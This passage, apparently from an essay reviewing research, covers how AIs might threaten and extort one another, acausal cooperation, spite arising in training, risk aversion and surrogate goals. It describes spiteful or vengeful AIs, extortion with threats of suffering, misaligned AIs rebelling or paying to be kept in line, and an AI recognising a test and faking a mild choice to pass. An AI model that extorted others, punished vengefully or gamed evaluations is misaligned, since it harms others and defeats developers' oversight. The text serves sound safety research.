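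Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, and doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety. A reviewer of the essay agreed that reasoning is a better model of acausal trade than simulation, and that it helps to think about the whole acausal economy, but had doubts about the rest. Human moral philosophy may reflect peculiarities of life on Earth, and Critch has given little mathematical support for the special role of boundaries. Powerful agents with little to fear may find the norms less compelling than weaker ones do. It is also unclear who the norms would protect, since other civilizations might consider humans too primitive to count, or exclude us because of how we treat animals. The proofs didn't convince the reviewer either, because searching for them is intractable and the results don't extend far beyond simple games.

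Norms also depend on how many agents take part, and acausal networks may tend to shrink. When members leave, those who remain have less to gain, so they contribute less. For example, if each member's contribution is proportional to the number of other members and half the members leave, total contributions fall to about a quarter of what they were.

A network might lose members, or never gain them, for several reasons. Agents may be so varied that nobody can work out which ones exist. Their values may be hard to satisfy together, or their decision procedures and ideas of fairness may be incompatible. Some designers may deliberately build AIs that ignore acausal considerations. Even so, there could be so many potential members that a great deal of trade happens anyway.

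Many of these obstacles also apply to extortion, since a threatener has to guess which targets exist and how they reason. But extortion may need only one sufficiently predictable kind of target, while an embargo needs many participants whose trade is worth having. If half of all AIs ignored acausal considerations, there would be about half as many potential victims, but the network that might punish extortion would lose around three quarters of its value. Making AIs ignore acausal reasoning therefore protects those AIs but leaves fewer agents to support norms that could protect the others.

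### If agents correlate mainly with those who share their values

In the toy model, cooperation depends on a reasonably strong correlation between agents with different values. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni makes this claim about humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

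Buhler made a similar argument in 2023 and now regards it as a weaker version of DiGiovanni's. It has two premises. First, correlation between two agents' decisions most likely results from a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design. Agents with unrelated origins can converge, as animals sometimes do, but two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. Second, a common origin also tends to produce similar values. So the agents whose decisions correlate with yours probably want much the same things as you, and are not a representative sample of the universe's cooperators. There may be exceptions, but Buhler doubts that anyone could work out what they value well enough to help them.

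Oesterheld anticipated part of this objection and argued that a decision theory is compatible with all kinds of values. Two agents can both follow EDT while one wants art and the other wants paperclips. Buhler thinks a shared decision theory is not enough, because the agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have received compatible evidence. Finnveden sees merit in both positions. The argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever your values are, which suggests a correlation across values. But your decision may be evidence mainly about agents who are especially similar to you, and sharing your values may be part of being similar.

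Nguyen and Aldred hope that agents in very different situations can still face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting everyone who practices ECL. A commenter on their companion piece objected that helping someone at a real loss to yourself is a concrete decision, which may be evidence only about others in that concrete situation. Making that decision doesn't retroactively make your earlier commitment genuine. An AI that can bind its future self might avoid this problem, but humans mostly can't.

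AIs might also be an exception to Buhler's second premise. Developers can give near-identical systems different goals, so two AIs with different goals could share an origin and reason almost identically. In a large enough universe, distant near-copies of Earth may contain near-copies of our AIs with other goals. It is unclear whether these AIs correlate with each other as strongly as copies with the same goal do, but the gap could be much smaller than it is between humans and aliens.

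There is no consensus on any of this. The Center on Long-Term Risk has published much of the research on ECL, but says the topic is not currently one of its research priorities.

If DiGiovanni is right, acausal reasoning would restrain threats much less than hoped. Threateners and their targets usually have different values. An AI that threatens an agent with different values would learn little from its own choice about whether such agents will threaten it, so it would have little acausal reason to hold back. For the same reason, it would have little acausal reason to follow the compromise that gives weight to suffering.

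Some of the feared harm would disappear as well. An EDT agent gives in to a distant threatener only if giving in is evidence that the threatener will spare it. If that evidence comes from a similarity between the two, it may be too weak to matter. But a threatener can predict its target without resembling it, just as a chess program can predict a beginner's blunder without playing like a beginner. A target that knows a capable threatener is predicting it would still have to take the threat seriously, and DiGiovanni's argument is no reason to expect fewer threats of this kind.

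The correlation between agents with the same values would also remain. As with ordinary threats, an EDT agent might punish a refusal because doing so is evidence that like-minded agents elsewhere punish too, and that their targets often concede. ECL could have outweighed this with evidence that agents with other values were punishing it in the same way. Without that evidence, the agent keeps its reason to punish but loses its main acausal reason for mercy. Similarly, each refusal by a target would still be evidence that like-minded targets refuse, so both sides would have more reason to stand firm.

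## Motives that make harming others attractive

The threateners discussed so far mostly punish refusal because they bound themselves to do it or are following a policy that once looked worthwhile. An AI that wants to hurt anyone who refuses it needs neither reason to punish refusal. Few developers would want such an AI, but training could produce one by accident, including training meant to teach cooperation.

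### What spite does to bargaining

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. A generally spiteful agent wants this regardless of who the others are. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent can also be spiteful toward a particular group. Among humans, general spite is rare, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere, and hatred of other groups seems to have played a large part in genocides.

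Spite makes conflict feel less costly and victory more rewarding. In Fearon's example, two evenly matched states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. Both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to going to war. Suppose each state would pay up to 50 cents to take a dollar from the other. War still costs it $20, but the other side's $20 loss is worth $10 to it, so war feels as if it costs only $10. Winning everything instead of half gains it $50 and deprives the other side of $50, which feels like a gain of $75. Each state now insists on at least $43.33, and the range of possible deals shrinks from $40 to about $13. If each would pay a full dollar to take a dollar from the other, no split is better for both than war.

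Suppose the earlier threatener, which loses 1 by carrying out a threat that hurts the target by 50, values each unit of the target's loss at 0.02. Carrying out the threat then no longer leaves it worse off. If it values each unit at 0.05, it gains 1.5. A CDT agent with this motive would follow through without binding itself, and a target's policy of refusal wouldn't deter it, because it gains from threatening even someone certain to refuse. It also prefers greater harms, and would gain 4 if it could inflict 100 while still losing only 1, whereas an ordinary threatener has no use for more harm than it takes to persuade the target.

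General spite makes extortion harder. An agent that hates everyone wants to harm the target even after a concession, so the target has little reason to concede. A vengeful agent wants to harm only those who wrong it. If it regards refusal as a wrong, which is easy if it thinks its demand was fair, its threat and its promise to spare those who concede are both credible.

Macé and colleagues note that spite does not necessarily raise total losses, because others might give in to an agent they know to be vengeful. But spite could stop well-intentioned AIs from forming alliances that would deter misaligned ones.

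### How training might select for spite

Training could favor spite because spite works as a commitment to carry out threats. If training produces an agent that wants to harm those who refuse its demands, and opponents can tell, they will concede more often and the agent will score higher than agents that back down. The agent wants the harm for its own sake, not as a strategy, but training preserves that desire because it raises the agent's score. Economists have studied human preferences this way in "indirect evolutionary game theory". In their models, the effect disappears if opponents can't observe an agent's preferences, so it may be strongest among AIs that can inspect one another. Spite can be selected for in this way in games like Chicken, where each driver gains less from going straight when the other is more likely to do so.

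Training can also reward harming others directly. Suppose two agents compete, and each can either raise its own score by 2 or lower its rival's by 3. If training rewards each agent for its own score, both learn to raise their own. But if training keeps whichever agent scores higher, lowering the rival's score gives the bigger advantage, so both learn to hurt each other and may come to value doing so. Forethought finds it plausible that training AIs only on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, would make spite more likely. It suggests comparing such AIs with ones that also play cooperative games.

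An AI that learns from people may pick up their spite. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of research on revenge, which found that people say they take revenge to deter, but choose punishments more to fit the offense than to prevent future harm. In economic games, they take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. An AI trained to imitate people could learn to value retaliation whether or not it deters anyone.

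Finally, an AI might generalize badly from lessons that contain little or no spite. Human vengefulness probably developed because it deterred attackers, yet various religions have condemned sinners to eternal torment. Language models can also generalize in surprising ways. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and elsewhere found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

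### A punishment that training never corrects

A toy example from Macé and colleagues illustrates how a harsh punishment could survive training. The numbers here are invented. Suppose AIs repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. An agent using a policy called grim trigger cooperates until the other defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 in the current round, but 1 instead of 3 in each later round. Since there are nine later rounds on average, defecting gains 2 and loses 18, so nobody defects.

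A much milder policy would also deter defection. If an agent punished for only two rounds and then forgave, a defector would still lose about 3.4 on average. But as long as nobody defects, both policies earn exactly 3 per round, so training doesn't favor the milder one. Nor would it correct a policy of torturing defectors forever, because the torture would never happen. Developers would see only cooperative AIs until one defected after training, perhaps by mistake.

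Grim trigger might also make an AI want to punish others. Macé and colleagues suggest that training may produce a simple desire to punish defectors more easily than the ability to work out which punishment would be useful each time.

This example assumes that training has already settled. In practice, agents make mistakes, especially early on, and each mistake sets off the punishment. Grim trigger then hurts the punisher too, since it also gets 1 instead of 3, and this creates some pressure toward forgiveness. But that pressure depends on how much the punisher loses, so training may hardly correct a punishment that takes almost nothing to inflict, however terrible it is for the victim.

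### Telling punishment from vengeance

Others could freely take advantage of an AI that never punished anyone, so reciprocity requires some willingness to punish. Macé and colleagues want AIs to punish to deter bad behavior, not because they want to harm the wrongdoer. It is hard to tell which motive an AI has learned.

Checking whether an AI still punishes when this can't deter anyone, for example in a final round that nobody else will ever hear about, may not reveal whether it is vengeful. A vengeful AI would punish then, but an updateless AI might too, because its policy of punishing could have deterred others earlier. Macé and colleagues think we might in principle want AIs to have updateless punishment policies, but that this may be difficult in practice, especially when developers have little influence over what an AI wants. I would add that developers who reward updateless punishment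 are rewarding behavior that vengeance would also produce, so they may end up with a vengeful AI.

The two motives can lead to punishments of different severity. Deterrence requires only enough harm to outweigh what a wrongdoer gains, so an AI that cares only about deterrence should choose the mildest punishment that works. Developers could offer an AI a mild and a harsh punishment that deter equally well and see which it picks, although a capable AI might recognize the test and choose the mild one to pass.

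In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, Nguyen worries that an AI could develop extreme spite by learning from human ideas about justice, since many people value punishment even when it achieves nothing else. Nguyen suggests showing language models examples of punishments that people consider just and checking whether the models then recommend extreme ones. In an exchange that Nguyen describes as cherry-picked, GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for Hitler if we could revive him and keep him alive forever. One answer is weak evidence about how models generally reason, but it illustrates a danger in matching punishments to crimes. If a crime has millions of victims, a proportionate punishment could be astronomically long, even if a much shorter one would deter the crime just as well.

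A sense of justice could also help us. Forethought suggests that AIs with one might be better disposed toward humans who had treated digital minds well. Presumably they might also be worse disposed toward those who hadn't.

### Training against spite

Macé and colleagues propose remedies that mostly remove one of the pressures toward spite. Developers could judge each competing agent by its own score instead of keeping the highest scorer, and reward agents for benefiting others. They could drop environments that resemble the game Chicken and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, though some alignment methods, such as having AIs debate each other, depend on competition. They could tell the people who provide training examples not to retaliate pointlessly, and filter out examples in which someone does. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalize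 spiteful responses, which would help with grim trigger by bringing out punishments that the AI otherwise never uses. Developers will be reluctant to adopt any of these changes that makes AIs much less capable.

A newer technique, inoculation prompting, might help when developers can't remove every bad example. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and leave it out when they use the model. With the instruction present, fitting the examples requires less change to the model's general character. Work by the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that this can suppress several unwanted traits, but that similar instructions may bring them back.

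These remedies matter most if alignment fails, which is also when developers have the least control over an AI's goals. If an AI's final goals depend heavily on motives it acquires early in training, developers need to predict which motives training will produce and what goals those motives will become. If final goals instead depend mainly on what training rewards, rewarding less spiteful behavior should help, unless the AI is only pretending to share the goal. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can reduce spite in misaligned AIs. They still think it is worth working on, because some remedies may require few resources and because agents tend to protect their preferences from change, so an AI that starts without spite might stay that way indefinitely.

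Spite may also come with other malevolent traits. A commenter on Nguyen's essay pointed out that such traits often occur together in humans, and might do so in AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* similarly suggests that language models learn "personas", or bundles of traits that go together in their training text. If so, training an AI to bargain ruthlessly could make it crueler in general. The Center now also studies motives such as sadism and punitiveness, which could lead an AI to cause suffering even when it has nobody to bargain with.

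### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

Others have a reason to offer a spiteful agent better terms. In the war example, suppose only one state is spiteful and would give up as much as 50 cents to make the other lose a dollar. It insists on at least $43.33, while the other still accepts anything above $30. If they settle in the middle of the range both accept, the spiteful state gets about $57 instead of $50. Removing spite from an AI that shares human values could therefore shift resources to rivals that don't share them.

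Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small. Rivals may not know enough about an AI's preferences to notice that it has become less spiteful, or they may have made their own commitments regardless of those preferences. The remedies are also most likely to make a difference when alignment has failed, and in that case the AI that gets worse deals doesn't share our values. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

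That seems right to me given what we know now, though rivals may become much better at reading an AI's preferences. Spite that rivals can't detect brings an AI no better deals and still makes it quicker to fight. If they can detect it, an aligned AI may be able to protect itself by committing to a limited punishment, which is less dangerous than wanting to hurt people.

### Risk aversion

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is to make it affordable to pay misaligned AIs not to rebel. In its main example, an AI values a wealth of *w* dollars at

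*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>.

No amount of wealth is worth more than 1 to this AI. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

The same preferences would discourage some threats. The table shows how likely a target must be to concede before a threat is worth making, for a risk-neutral AI and for one with this utility function.

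| Gain from concession | Loss from carrying out the threat | Break-even, risk-neutral | Break-even, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| $1,000 | $100 | 9.1% | 63% |
| $1,000 | $1 | 0.1% | 1% |

As with the earlier example of diminishing returns, the effect is much weaker for threats that take almost nothing to carry out.

It also makes an AI easier to threaten. Suppose a target would lose $100 by conceding and $500 if the threat were carried out. A risk-neutral target concedes only if it thinks the threat has more than a 20% chance of being carried out, but one with this utility function concedes if the chance is above about 1.2%, so a threatener would need very little credibility.

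Forethought argues that outsiders would struggle to bribe a risk-averse AI. If it sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from us and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay, it would refuse even an offer of the whole universe. The same argument doesn't apply to threats. The AI's utility function is bounded above but not below, so a threatener can make up for low credibility by threatening something worse. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that felt this way about suffering would be an almost ideal target for extortion.

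Forethought discusses such cases mainly as a problem for obedience. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within constraints. Threats of suffering should have less influence on an AI that considers its own serious violations of those constraints the worst outcomes. But if the AI turns out misaligned, developers won't have chosen which outcomes it considers worst.

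Acausal reasoning could also weaken some kinds of risk aversion. An EDT agent may see its choice as evidence about what many copies of it will choose when facing independent gambles, and gambling looks safer when wins and losses average out across the copies. Forethought's utility function avoids this problem because an agent with that function that rejects each gamble in an independent set also rejects the whole set. An AI that only roughly follows the function might still become more willing to gamble.

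In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to behave like a risk-averse character described in the first person. The two Gemma models took on the trait much more fully than the two Qwen models. All four also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards and agreed somewhat less with EDT, while three agreed more with CDT. Dhoot and colleagues think the shift away from EDT suits risk aversion because of the argument about copies. The shift also suggests that developers may not be able to teach risk aversion and acausal cooperation separately. The preference for immediate rewards could be a problem too, since the benefit of refusing a threat often comes only later, when fewer threats arrive.

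Some models are already mildly risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, while two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5's risk premium, for example, rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. Forethought's example AI is far more cautious and would take a certain $70 over a 50% chance of any sum, however large.

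### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

Economists usually model risk aversion and diminishing returns as the same thing, but Nguyen suggests it might be worth separating them. Diminishing returns can matter even without uncertainty, because an AI that already has most of what it wants gains little from a concession.

Nguyen calls preferences "fussy" if they are hard to satisfy. This could mean that few possible worlds would satisfy the agent, that it would be dissatisfied by default, or that it demands a lot in a deal. An unfussy AI can still be a good target for threats. An AI that wants only one star system, which it already has, gains nothing from others' concessions, so it has no reason to make threats. But a rival that could destroy the system could demand everything else the AI controls, and the AI would lose nothing it values by agreeing. Nobody would have to carry out the threat,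 but the rival would end up richer and better able to threaten others.

Several people Nguyen has talked to think it is very important for an AI to have something to lose. An AI that can keep what it values by cooperating has a reason to avoid conflict, whereas one with nothing to lose may as well fight for a small chance of getting what it wants. A commenter on the essay saw ideological fanaticism as the opposite extreme, since fanatics refuse to compromise, often hate outsiders and may not even see death as the end. Paying AIs, as Forethought proposes, would give them something to lose, but other agents could then threaten to take it away.

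## Redirecting threats: surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

The defenses discussed so far are meant to prevent threats or make them fail. Another approach is to try to make the result harmless when a target refuses and the threatener follows through.

### A goal for threats to hit

Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Alice then changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If this works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

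Preventing the sphere is a surrogate goal. It doesn't matter to Alice's original values, and she adopts it only so that threats will target it. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

Surrogate goals don't stop extortion. Alice still gives in about as often as before, and only the consequences of a refusal change. Few people could adopt such a goal at will, but developers might be able to build one into an AI.

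The idea works only if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a threat against the surrogate goal as to an equally credible threat against its real goals. DiGiovanni calls this concession equivalence. A reliable policy of responding this way would be enough, so the target doesn't strictly need a new goal. If the threatener also finds attacking the surrogate slightly less burdensome, it has a reason to switch.

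The earlier threatener gains 10 from a concession and loses 1 by causing suffering that its target values at −50. Half of all targets concede. Suppose the targets adopt a surrogate goal, and the threatener would lose 0.9 by making a sphere.

| | Threat to cause suffering | Threat to make a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's average gain | 4.5 | 4.55 |
| Threats executed out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Target's average loss, by its original values | 30 | 5 |

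The threatener slightly prefers to threaten a sphere. It carries out as many threats as before, but nobody suffers when it does.

Targets have to concede to sphere threats almost as often as they would to threats of suffering. If they conceded to only 49% of sphere threats, the threatener would gain 4.44 on average and would go back to threatening suffering. Targets could leave a wider margin by choosing a surrogate that is easier to attack. If the threatener lost only 0.1 by making a sphere, it would prefer spheres as long as at least 46% of targets conceded. But the concession rate at which it breaks even would fall from 9% to 1%, so it would start threatening targets that concede 5% of the time, which it previously had no reason to threaten.

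A surrogate that is easy to attack can also make each concession larger. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), the two sides bargain over a payment *R*. Suppose the threat is fully credible, and carrying it out would lose the target *T* and the threatener *C*. The Nash bargaining solution then maximizes (*T* − *R*)(*C* + *R*), which gives

*R* = (*T* − *C*) / 2.

If *T* is 50 and *C* is 20, the target pays 15. With a surrogate that reduces *C* to 1, it pays 24.5.

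For these reasons, Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive as they were. If the goal made threats less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting it. They would target the original goal, which is all the agent cares about when it decides whether to adopt a surrogate.

The target may not have the information it needs to get this balance right. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that usually at least one side doesn't know exactly how attractive the different threats are. If the threatener actually loses 1.2 by making a sphere, rather than 0.9, it gains only 4.4 on average from threatening to make one, and will threaten to cause suffering instead.

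### Choosing a surrogate

A surrogate goal shouldn't distract an agent from its other goals, so Baumann picks something that hardly ever occurs. Alternatively, the agent could mind spheres only when someone makes them as a threat, but then it would have to tell threats from trades, which is difficult.

Bob might also threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests that Alice should care more about larger spheres, without any upper limit, so that if Bob wants a bigger threat, he can threaten to make a larger sphere instead of also threatening to kill her.

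Then Bob has to believe her. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she would rather keep that secret, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. AIs could let others inspect or simulate them, or have the surrogate goal from the start.

A further problem, which seems particularly serious for threats of suffering, is that many agents may care about the same suffering. In Baumann's version, Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill Alice works on the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere works only on her, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. Similarly, a threat to cause suffering might extract payments from every compassionate agent that learns of it. Those agents might need to share a surrogate goal to redirect the threat, but each may be tempted to choose a different one that attracts fewer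 threats.

The other problem is that a threatener that can't communicate with its target is unlikely to guess that the target's surrogate goal is, say, to avoid platinum spheres of a certain size. Baumann thinks such agents might need a surrogate that is an obvious choice for all of them. No surrogate is obvious, so surrogate goals look less useful against acausal extortion than against ordinary threats.

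Yudkowsky objects that an agent with a surrogate goal won't want to keep it. Alice now wants to prevent the sphere from being made, so she has the same reason as before to protect that goal with another surrogate. She might also delete the goal, since nobody would make the sphere except to threaten her. Yudkowsky suggests replacing the sphere with something that happens naturally often enough to be worth preventing. Baumann suggests that Alice could bind herself not to change her values again, and doesn't consider the problem insurmountable.

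### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turned the idea into a general theory. In its main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it, and trusts the delegate's judgment more than its own. By default, both delegates raise armies, because being armed is better whatever the other side does. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

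The countries can instead agree to forbid armies, while rewarding their delegates as if two unarmed demands led to war.

| | Payoffs with armies, and delegates' rewards without them | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

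The delegates face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing else changes. The countries don't have to predict what their delegates will do, but each has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that sends an army against an unarmed neighbor gets 5 and leaves the neighbor with −5.

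To state this formally, write Π(*G*) for the outcome the delegates reach in a game *G*, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> for how good an outcome is for player *i*. A changed game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on *G* if, with certainty,

*u*<sub>*i*</sub>(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*.

An SPI is strict if at least one player also has some chance of doing better. To prove that a game is an SPI, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

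*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to an outsider who decides which game others will play. For example, the outsider might choose between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. A company setting the rules for its AIs' negotiations could be in a similar position.

DiGiovanni defines SPIs more broadly in the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. Let *p* be the list of programs, or conditional commitments, that determine what the agents do, and let *f* be a way of changing them. Then *f* is an SPI if, for every *p* in some set *P*, each agent does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*. A surrogate goal satisfies this only approximately, because a threatener that loses slightly less by carrying out a threat may demand slightly more.

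DiGiovanni illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A will demand a 50% share no matter what. B will demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

An SPI can prevent this by adding a renegotiation step. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But if each sees that the other's program also allows renegotiation, both propose that a failed negotiation should lead to each side attempting a takeover without doomsday devices. Their proposals match, so they fight this way, which both prefer to doomsday. If either program doesn't allow renegotiation, the agents follow their original plans. Agents could go further and agree to honor the result of a simulated war, for which single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

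DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually unlikely to backfire. An AI trained to be more cooperative in general might make smaller demands, which others could exploit, or it might insist on a standard of fairness its opponent rejects. With an SPI, A and B don't need to agree on what is fair, and neither changes its demand. Surrogate goals also don't change how often the target concedes, so they avoid the risk of making an AI slightly more resistant to threats without deterring them. These advantages assume that expecting an SPI's protection doesn't lead agents to change their original demands.

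### Incentives to demand more

That assumption may well be false. In the earlier example, two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Because a fight would leave both with nothing, locking in was better for an AI only if the chance of the other doing so was below 20%.

Suppose both AIs agree to replace any fight with a simulated war that is worth 30 to each of them on average. The threshold rises to 50%. Without the agreement, two AIs that each put the probability at 30% would have waited and received 50 each. With it, both lock in and get 30. The simulated war is better for them than a real one, but they would have done better without the agreement.

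If a real war would be catastrophic, giving up 20 to rule it out could easily be worthwhile. But an AI that makes a larger demand because it expects a simulated war will fight a real one against any opponent that has also locked in and isn't taking part in the SPI.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that agents might impose before agreeing to an SPI. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have if its counterpart hadn't taken part. An agent that agrees to an SPI under this condition has no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. Foreknowledge independence means that an agent makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

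The two AIs in the example satisfy participation independence, since each fixed its demand before learning what the other would do. But they violate foreknowledge independence, because neither would have locked in its demand if it had known that no simulated war was available. DiGiovanni leaves open whether SPIs require this stronger condition. The example is a reason to want the condition, since an SPI that violates it could increase the danger from agents that don't use the SPI.

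DiGiovanni relates foreknowledge independence to an objection by Kovarik, who finds the usual framing of SPIs unrealistic because it requires everyone to go on bargaining as if SPIs didn't exist. Once developers knew that failed negotiations did little damage, they would have a reason to make their AIs more aggressive, and others might find this hard to detect. Developers could do this unintentionally, by keeping whichever AIs get the best deals. In repeated dealings, an agent might also reject an SPI that would benefit it, hoping the other side will offer one with better terms.

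The worry about aggression is weaker if an agent adopts a surrogate goal before making its other bargaining decisions. It then wants to avoid platinum spheres as much as suffering, so it has no reason to take more risks than before. If someone sets the demands first, they won't yet care about the spheres and so may accept more risk. Oesterheld makes a similar point about a person who will have an AI manage their resources in 20 years and who makes many decisions differently until then because they know they will use surrogate goals. This seems to be a danger for AI companies, which make many choices about how their systems bargain and won't care about platinum spheres.

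### Better than the default, but is it best?

Oesterheld has also identified a gap in the justification for SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates it. An SPI of the original kind is better for everyone than letting delegates play the real game, but that doesn't show it is better than all the agents' other options.

In the earlier table, adopting a surrogate goal reduces the target's average loss from 30 to 5. But the target might instead build a delegate that never concedes. If threateners can see this and leave the target alone as a result, the target loses nothing. Improving on the default would then not be enough reason to choose the surrogate goal.

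DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by finding changes that improve on any policy. For example, the delegate that never concedes could also have a surrogate goal. Some threateners may have committed to threatening everyone before they learned its policy. The delegate would refuse them all, but if spheres were slightly easier to make, these threateners would carry out their threats by making spheres. The target could then decide how firm to be separately from what threats should be aimed at.

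### Agreeing on an improvement

There may be many ways to replace a destructive outcome with a better one, and the agents may disagree about which to use. Suppose two AIs would rather settle a dispute by lottery than fight. If one insists on a 60% chance of winning and the other insists on an even chance, they have a new bargaining problem, and if they fail to solve it, they fight after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

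*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial solution for agents that can read each other's programs. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get 0. Each may insist on its favorite slot because it thinks the other will probably yield. If both insist, renegotiation lets them fall back to the third slot.

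Their first result is that each agent prefers to allow some form of renegotiation. Renegotiation changes the outcome only if both sides accept the same improvement, so an agent won't do worse by allowing it. The result assumes that each agent is certain others won't bargain harder against it for being willing to renegotiate, and that an agent allows renegotiation when it expects to do equally well either way.

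To handle disagreements, each program names a set of improvements it would accept, and the agents choose from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. An agent's minimum is the value to it of the efficient outcome it likes least, which is 1 in the scheduling example. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents have no reason to exclude improvements that raise the other side only to that side's minimum. If both include these, each is guaranteed at least its own minimum. Each program can vary its offers according to the other's program, so an agent can accept less from a stubborn partner without losing a better deal with a generous one.

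The result looks impressive in the threat example. The efficient outcomes are a concession, worth 10 to the threatener and −10 to the target, and no threat, worth 0 to each. The target's minimum is therefore −10 and the threatener's is 0. If the target refused, it might destroy 10 units of its own resources, and the threatener would then not carry out its threat, so nobody would suffer. The target would lose 10 instead of 50, and the threatener would lose nothing instead of 1.

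The threatener's break-even point would also fall from 9% to zero, so it would lose nothing by threatening every target it found. In his agenda, DiGiovanni credits Finnveden with a related criticism of the published method. The method offers the fallback to anyone whose program can renegotiate, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would probably fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it.

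The results also rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that agents can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded in different circumstances. The second is that they choose their programs simultaneously, although DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not need this. Agents might also condition their demands on rough information, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all. An agent that doesn't use SPIs might then bargain harder against those that do.

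The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that such transparency can also make aggressive commitments more attractive. Even if everything works, agents are guaranteed only the minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they can still fail to improve on it.

### Promises that others can check afterward

It may be hard to prove that a delegate has a surrogate goal, especially if the delegate is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check by watching what happens. The players first promise which real moves they will make for each combination of symbolic moves. Each player then writes down a symbolic move and reveals it. A court or a player's reputation can enforce these promises without anyone inspecting how the players think.

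Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. They consider a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never concede voluntarily, because swerving is always better for it.

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the symbolic game |
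|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

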